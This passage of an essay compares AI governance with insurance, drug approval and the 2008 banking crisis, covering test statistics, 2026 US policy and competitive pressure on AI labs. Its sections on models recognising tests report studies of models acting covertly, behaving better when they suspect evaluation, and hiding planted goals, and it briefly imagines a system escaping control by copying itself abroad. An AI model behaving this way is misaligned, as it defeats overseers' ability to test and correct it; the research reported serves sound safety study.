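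The first specialist policies set conditions. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 that pays out if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC's customers must meet its safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check every quarter that they do. These checks are much closer to Underwriters Laboratories' product testing than to a cyber insurer's questionnaire, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce accidents.

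Frontier developers can buy somewhat more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and had to use its own money. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, equal to a third of OpenAI's reported insurance limit, to strengthen community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

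The gap is much larger for catastrophes:

| Amount | Insurance available | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Largest specialist AI policy CSIS describes | |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover | |
| $1.5 billion | | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $10 billion | | NotPetya cyberattack, worldwide |
| $20 billion | Most one company can buy for any risk, by Trout's estimate | |
| $1.1 trillion | Capital behind all US property and casualty insurance | |
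| $16 trillion | | Coronavirus pandemic, United States, by one estimate |

The $1.1 trillion also has to pay for hurricanes, house fires and car crashes. A trillion-dollar AI accident would use up nearly all of it, even if every insurer in the country had agreed to share the loss. Compulsory cover at the $20 billion limit wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem either, because for the developer with $50 billion in assets, it would raise the combined benefit of the $200 million precaution only from $25 million to $35 million a year.

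### Which AI harms insurers can govern

Insurers are best placed to govern accidents that are frequent, visible and limited in size. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff accept that self-driving car crashes may fit this description, because they are hard to hide and could become numerous enough to support reliable predictions. Errors by a diagnostic tool or document checker used by one company may also fit, if the insurer can measure how often they occur.

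A lack of data is the main obstacle to insuring many everyday uses of chatbots and agents. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may cause a loss small enough to insure, but its owner has little reason to report it. Better reporting could make many of these harms insurable. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and CSIS proposes a confidential national database for less serious failures, modelled on the one for aviation near misses. Neither would help much with a biased hiring system whose victims don't know about it. Harm that emerges decades later is also hard to insure, as insurers learned from claims over asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s.

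Insurers lack the capital to cover failures that spread through a widely used model. Tran observes that governments often have to act as reinsurer of last resort for disasters on this scale. An industry report summarised by CSIS proposes an AI version of Price-Anderson, with about $500 million of private cover and, above that, a pool in the low tens of billions. Nuclear operators spread their pool across 95 reactors, whereas five frontier developers would each have to contribute $4 billion to raise $20 billion. The government would still have to decide how to handle losses larger than the pool.

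Trout agrees that no private company can insure against human extinction, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to make it less likely too. A limit on cover weakens this argument, because the insurer loses nothing more once the damage exceeds the limit. Suppose an insurer will pay at most $500 million for any accident. One possible accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, while another would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance. The insurer expects to lose $5 million a year from the first and $500,000 from the second, so it has ten times as much reason to prevent the first, even though the expected harm from the second is a hundred times greater.

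## Drug approval as a model for systems nobody fully understands

Liability and insurance let a company decide when to release its product. Approval regulation gives that decision to a regulator, so it can prevent harm that no company or insurer could pay for. Drug approval is the best-known example, and governance optimists have a particular reason to cite it because doctors prescribe many drugs that nobody fully understands.

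### Drugs with no known mechanism

Psychiatrists have given lithium to people with mania since 1949, and researchers still disagree about why it works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without an agreed explanation of how they cause unconsciousness. The makers of modafinil, which helps people with narcolepsy stay awake, state on its American label that the mechanism is unknown. In 2012 Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug acts) and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism.

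The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved drugs without fully understanding how they work, relying on trials that showed what the drugs did to patients. An optimist can therefore argue that regulators can regulate an AI model they can't explain, because they can still measure how often it gives dangerous advice.

That is a good argument, but knowing the mechanism helps when circumstances change. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, wrote in 2019 that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer without knowing why it is right. The debt grows as such answers interact. Twenty drugs can be combined in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody runs trials on them all. A pharmacologist who knows how the drugs work can guess which combinations are dangerous. AI agents that work with one another and with other software create the same problem.

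Drug regulators also know a great deal about the human body, even when they know little about the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that long research on liver damage has shown regulators where to look for harm and how to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI model can fail.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company starts with cells and animals, looking for signs of poisoning. Before giving the drug to people in the United States, it must send the FDA its results and a plan for the trials. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Three phases of human trials follow. The times and success rates below come from a 2021 study of the previous decade by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group:

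| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Average time | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Do larger trials confirm the benefit and reveal side effects? | 300–3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | | 1.3 years | 91% |

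Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that about 8% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, after an average of ten and a half years. The FDA rejects few of the drugs it reviews. Most failures happen earlier, in tests that companies might have skipped or shortened if they hadn't needed its approval.

The FDA's veto also changes how companies behave over time. Newer drugs earn more than older ones, so even a profitable company needs the FDA's goodwill for its next application. And because every company needs approval, none can get ahead by selling an untested drug.

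After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can demand new warnings, require further studies or remove a drug from sale. This is the weakest stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises to do further research.

Drug approval also gives some reason to think that competition between countries need not cause a race to the bottom. European regulators once demanded less evidence than the FDA did, but Europe moved towards the American system rather than pulling American standards down. Many observers now consider Europe's rules the stricter of the two.

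### The disasters behind the 1938 and 1962 laws

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government act against bad drugs only once they were on sale. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Massengill's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an elixir, a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

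Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could normally sell it.

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 children around the world were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence from the company that wanted to sell thalidomide there, and the drug never went on general sale. But that company had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised trials.

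The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required proof that a drug worked, tightened control over human trials, and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the agency did not object in time. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Kelsey had already kept it off the US market using the 1938 law. Ordinary regulation therefore prevented a catastrophe in the United States, although Congress had created her powers only after an earlier catastrophe.

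### What a clean test can prove

If each patient who takes a drug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious reaction, the chance that none of 3,000 patients has one is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. If the true rate were higher, a trial with no serious reactions would be even less likely. So after such a trial of 3,000 people, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

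The general rule is that *n* clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3/*n*. The last column below shows what that bound would allow if people then used the product a billion times:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
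| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The FDA approved the diabetes drug troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, in 1997, after trials in which about 2,500 people took it and none suffered liver failure. Dozens of patients did after it went on sale, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2000. About 2% of the trial participants had markedly raised liver enzymes, which doctors could recognise as a warning because they understood the liver. By contrast, a tester who sees something odd in an AI model may not know whether it matters.

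AI is easier to test than a drug in one respect, because developers can run far more trials. No drug company could recruit 3 million volunteers, but if a short question costs one cent to run and grade, 3 million AI trials cost $30,000. At $10 for a long agent task, they cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could still afford.

The calculation assumes, however, that the trials are a fair sample of the product's later use. Criminals search for weaknesses by trying one request after another until something works, and then they can share the request. A one-in-a-million weakness might never affect ordinary users and still be exploited thousands of times.

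### Models that recognise tests

Trials also prove less if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence that models can do so has grown.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges.

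A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published an experiment on training models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding mistakes or secretly breaking rules. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected it was being tested.

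In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to draw firm conclusions about its alignment. References to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

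Test results can be misleading if a model recognises when it is being tested. If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 30 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Those 30 runs bound the failure rate at about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the tester wouldn't know which runs they were. If the model recognised every test, even 3 million clean runs would be no evidence of how it behaves in use.

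Regulators have dealt before with a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. AI testers can take a similar approach by replaying real tasks and checking behaviour after release. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

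### What interpretability can offer a regulator

An AI model is opaque because nobody writes its rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and a person can't tell how the model will behave by looking at those numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find patterns in them that correspond to ideas or steps of reasoning.

These methods can already help check a suspicious test result. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns and reran the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. A regulator could ask for that experiment whenever a model passes its tests but produces text saying they look artificial.

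In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability, the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The sample is tiny, and the researchers planted the goal themselves, but the result suggests that a regulator needs access to more than a finished product.

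Interpretability can't yet replace tests of behaviour. In another 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers traced the steps a model took to reach particular answers, and said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Finding a dangerous pattern would be good grounds for delaying a release, but failing to find one would be weak evidence of safety, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place or lacked the tools to detect it.

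### Where AI fits drug approval badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and find that frontier AI doesn't yet meet several of them. They neither endorse nor reject approval regulation for AI.

The FDA approves a particular molecule, and data from thousands of patients who take that molecule can be pooled. An AI model is less fixed, because a customer can retrain it on new data or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and either change may make it more dangerous. If every change needed approval, the regulator would get more applications than it could handle, but if none did, a company could win approval for a harmless version and then alter it.

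Drug regulators mostly know which harms are possible and can estimate how likely they are. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such risks from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. AI may be worse, because nobody can list all the possible events, so testers look for the dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine the end of the world.

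Unlike most drugs, a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it. Thieves or competitors can also copy it. One country's approval system therefore protects its citizens much less if companies elsewhere can release similar models without permission.

A new medicine is hard to conceal because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must agree to pay for it. Training a frontier model also leaves traces, including huge purchases of computing power, so a government could require data centres to report large training runs. But this rule would miss small developers if training became cheap, or if they could make an existing model much more capable by modifying it.

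The last difficulty is that an AI model can do harm before it is released, whereas an unsold drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research, and a thief can steal it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or for operating the data centres where they train and store models.

The FDA controls human drug trials as well as sales because people can be hurt during testing. A similar rule for AI would require companies to get permission before letting a powerful new model act on their internal systems or connect to the internet. Such a rule could have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. After a series of such containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal deployment,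 according to the institute.

Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could overcome many of these obstacles by starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learning from them. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. They acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

### The cost of delay

Keeping a good product off the market can also kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from Chilson's newsletter, gives the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart conditions. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for some of its main uses. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general caused tens of thousands per decade.

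Officials have little reason to count these deaths. If an approved drug kills someone, newspapers can name the victim and blame the FDA, but a patient who dies waiting for a drug usually goes unnoticed. Chilson's newsletter predicts that an AI regulator would have the same bias, with wider effects, because one model might help doctors, programmers and scientists at once. It adds that companies often replace AI models within 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop.

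The deaths from delay are serious, but a fair judgement would weigh them against the deaths and injuries that the FDA prevents by keeping out drugs like thalidomide and by discouraging companies from developing bad drugs. The right balance also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the usual standard of evidence was too strict for some deadly cancers with few treatments, and too lenient for some milder conditions. This is a reason to vary the standard rather than abolish approval.

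The comparison of timescales is also misleading. Most of the 10 to 15 years goes to research and trials, because patients need time to recover or relapse, while AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. People waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, unlike a patient with an untreated disease.

In a hypothetical case where a new model would be worth $10 billion a year more to society than the one it replaces, delaying its release by 30 days for testing would cost about $800 million. The delay would be worthwhile if the tests cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by more than 0.08 percentage points. Chilson would reasonably ask how anyone could know that the tests had reduced the risk by that much. To justify a year's delay, they would have to reduce it by a full percentage point, so the argument for brief tests doesn't justify copying the FDA's timetable.

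Approval also tends to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and the cost of long waits. Chilson's newsletter treats this as a serious drawback. Carpenter and Ezell think having few companies in an industry may be one of the conditions that make approval feasible, since a regulator can watch them all. Together, these points suggest limiting any approval rule to the few most capable models.

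### Hassett's proposal and the June 2026 order

For a few weeks in 2026, the US government seemed to be considering such a rule. On 6 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that officials were studying an order under which companies would release new models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon played down the remark.

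The draft order was much weaker than the comparison with the FDA implied. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it invited companies to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before launch, and ruled out compulsory licensing. Even so, President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him in the preceding hours.

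On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

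Being voluntary is not the only way this differs from drug approval. The classified test concerns cyber capabilities, so the order sets no threshold for a model that deceives its users or gives bad medical advice. The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to outsiders, so the order doesn't cover earlier use inside the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive, because a compulsory system would need a reliable way to measure danger and the order starts to build one.

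### What the testing centre can require

The order doesn't name the government's main civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

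These agreements can give CAISI unusually good access. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI can also test in classified settings and tell a company what it found.

But it can't make a company submit a model, hand over internal records, fix a fault or postpone a launch. NIST describes the changes that follow its tests as "voluntary product improvements". Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory. Just Security explains that the administration would need an existing law that grants the power or a new one from Congress.

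CAISI would struggle to act like the FDA even with that power. Federal News Network cites an estimate that it has about 30 staff and has received $30 million in total funding since 2024. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A small staff also lengthens delays. After Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers in 1992, its typical review time roughly halved within a decade.

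### A veto without a published test

The Commerce Department also used export controls to stop a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that this happened before the government could have set up its new classified tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable about two weeks later, after the department lifted the controls.

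Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for wide release.

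The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made the scheme voluntary in name only, since every developer could see what might happen if it refused. The threat probably worked, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to keep officials happy.

The result lacked the link between testing and permission that makes drug approval work. CAISI could test models but not block them. The Commerce Department blocked two models without a published standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet. A drug company, by contrast, knows what evidence the FDA expects and can challenge a refusal in court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

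Secrecy also removes much of the incentive to be careful, because a company can't invest in meeting a standard it hasn't seen. Forlini (2026) reported that in August officials showed several companies a draft of the testing framework but had no plans to publish it. In September, six companies signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to Conner (2026), the testing framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

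## The 2008 financial crisis and competitive pressure on risk management

American banks before 2008 had much of the oversight that AI companies now lack. Regulators published detailed rules and stationed examiners inside the largest banks, outside auditors checked the accounts, and every big bank had a risk department. Bank failure was also a familiar danger, and Congress had created the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1913 after a banking panic. Competitive pressure still led the banks to take ruinous risks, which counts against optimism that ordinary governance can manage the risks of an AI race.

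### How the race worked

In 2009 Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the 2008 financial crisis. In its January 2011 report, the commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed heavy borrowing, risky investments, weak supervision and failures of risk management. Six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report. Three of the others pointed out that European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and bank failures, and put more weight on a worldwide credit boom. The fourth dissenter blamed American housing policy.

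The 2008 crisis began with mortgages. Lenders earned a fee for each loan and sold the loans to banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors claims on the repayments. Because lenders and banks passed on much of the risk, they could earn more by making extra loans than by checking whether borrowers could repay.

Borrowing made the race faster. In this invented example, two banks each have $10 billion of their shareholders' money, and borrowing costs 5% a year:

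| | Cautious bank | Aggressive bank |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows | $90 billion | $290 billion |
| Good year, when assets earn 6% | +$1.5 billion | +$3.5 billion |
| Bad year, when assets lose 3% | −$7.5 billion | −$23.5 billion |

In good years the aggressive bank earns a 35% return for its shareholders and the cautious one earns 15%. The aggressive bank's share price rises, its staff get bigger bonuses, and investors ask the cautious bank's managers why they are falling behind. The aggressive bank fails in the bad year, but its shareholders can lose only their $10 billion. The bank is partly judgment-proof because its lenders, or taxpayers, bear the other $13.5 billion in losses.

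Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, described the pressure in July 2007 when he told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, and he later told the commission that no bank could credibly have stayed out of that business. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, recalls in his memoirs that Prince asked at a dinner that June whether regulators could order the banks to take fewer risks. Prince was in effect asking for the penalty that ends the two-firm game. He resigned in November 2007, and a year later the government had put $45 billion into Citigroup.

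Some banks did take less risk. JPMorgan Chase began cutting its holdings of risky mortgages in 2006 and was strong enough to buy its rival Bear Stearns in 2008. It benefited from its caution, but too late for its example to restrain other banks.

### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers made a record profit of $4.2 billion in 2007. It held $691 billion of assets on $22.5 billion of shareholders' capital, so a 3.3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. Its property loans and investments totaled $111 billion, almost five times its capital. It also relied on short-term loans, many of them overnight, that lenders could refuse to renew.

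The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote of the financial industry that "too often, risk management became risk justification." Lehman's managers wanted to grow faster than their competitors. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, and Michael Gelband, who ran the bond business, both warned against taking so much risk. Gelband left in 2007, and Lehman moved Antoncic to a job dealing with government regulators. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found that Lehman had raised its overall risk limit three times in a year, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion, and had left its property investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis.

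Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, concluded that its managers had made poor business judgments but that most of these gave creditors no grounds to sue. Lehman had set its own risk limits and was free to change them.

### Rating agencies

Most investors could not examine thousands of mortgages themselves, so they relied on credit ratings, mostly from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The bank that issued a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and if the bank expected a low rating from one agency, it could go to another.

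According to the commission, Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities its top rating, triple-A, which only six American companies held in early 2010. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Conflict of interest explains only part of this. The agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and an honest analyst could have made the same mistake. But an agency that corrected its model would have lost customers to one that didn't. Standard & Poor's didn't settle government claims over its ratings until 2015, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion, and Moody's didn't settle until 2017, when it agreed to pay $864 million.

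### Voluntary supervision

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began supervising the five largest investment banks, including Lehman and Bear Stearns. The banks volunteered, partly because European regulators would otherwise have supervised their European operations more closely. In return, the SEC let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September 2008, saying that recent months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". By then the programme had no firms left to supervise, because Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

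As Cox said, the programme failed, but only partly because it was voluntary. The SEC's inspector general found that staff had noticed Bear Stearns' heavy borrowing and concentration in mortgages but had not made it reduce either. Citigroup was under compulsory supervision by regulators with much greater powers, and it needed a rescue too. Officials hesitate to use their powers against a bank reporting record profits, and they would probably hesitate just as much with a successful AI company.

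Some lenders could choose their regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was widely considered lenient and was funded by fees from the companies it supervised. Congress later abolished the office.

### Containment and repair

Central banks then acted in their role as lenders of last resort, which is to lend to institutions that nobody else will lend to, so that a panic doesn't destroy sound businesses along with bad ones. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. It later lent to banks, money market funds and ordinary companies, and in October Congress authorised another $700 billion.

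The damage was still enormous. The commission counted nearly $11 trillion in lost household wealth and about four million families who had lost their homes. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, compared with about 25% in the Great Depression, when the Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail.

Governments also tightened the rules. New international standards raised the shareholders' capital that banks must hold from 2% to 7% of their risk-weighted assets. Large American banks must now pass regular stress tests designed by the Federal Reserve and write plans for closing down without a public rescue.

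Some of these reforms have weakened. Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse that month, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan for handling the bank's failure and arranged a sale to UBS.

The crisis suggests that ordinary governance can fail to control a risk that everybody understands, even in an industry with many regulators. It also suggests that institutions can contain such a failure and learn from it, provided that somebody has the means to stop the damage spreading.

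### A lender of last resort for AI

The Federal Reserve could stop the panic because frightened lenders wanted dollars, which it can create. It also already had legal authority for emergency lending when the crisis began. An equivalent institution for AI would need a large supply of whatever is scarce after an accident, which would vary with the accident.

If an AI company ran out of money, a government could lend to it. If a widely used model failed, hospitals and banks would need a substitute, so governments could reserve computing power and test backup models in advance. After a large cyberattack, people and AI systems able to find and repair damaged software quickly would be scarce. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Hugging Face sought this kind of emergency help privately, on a small scale, when it asked OpenAI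 for computing power after the July break-in had done its damage.

Weil suggests a public insurance backstop like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the American government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Such a backstop would compensate victims, but it would not stop an attack while it was happening.

The worst AI cases have no equivalent of an emergency loan to a bank. Nobody can recall a stolen model once thieves have copied it, or bring back people who die in an epidemic. If a system escaped human control, the closest equivalent would be the power to order data centres to shut down within hours, which would work only if the system had not copied itself to a country where the order did not apply. The expectation of rescue could also encourage recklessness, just as banks' lenders took less care when they expected the government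 to repay them.

### Competitive pressure inside AI companies

Documents and press reports show some of the same pressures in AI companies. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. That may be true, but people still need time to think of dangers the automated tests don't cover.

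Days later, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety requirements for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" those requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

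Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. It resembles Prince's remark, because in both cases the company's caution depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI's version is better, since a public announcement would at least warn everyone that standards were slipping. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, just as Lehman decided for itself whether to raise its risk limit.

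The clause may not last, because OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents stronger monitoring, alignment research and security as guides to how fast the company develops models. According to Constantin, the new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. A rival could use that computing power for research instead, and this advantage encourages a race to the bottom.

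Antoncic's removal may also have a parallel at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider can't settle the question from an organisation chart, but it would help to know whether anyone at OpenAI can still delay a launch, and how often they have done so.

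Anthropic provides evidence on the other side. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a company might be especially anxious to please investors.

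Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model, however, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research during the delay and can use what it learns once training starts.

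Both assessments could be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. A company acting alone may lose a lot of business while delaying dangerous AI very little.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland expects more from this measure. Using its own model of AI progress, his group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. All these figures are uncertain medians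 from one group's model.

A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could tell the pause from a normal gap between training runs. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to answer, if they are free to publish what they find.

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. Banks also competed for talented staff, mostly by offering bonuses.

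### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The two-page accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

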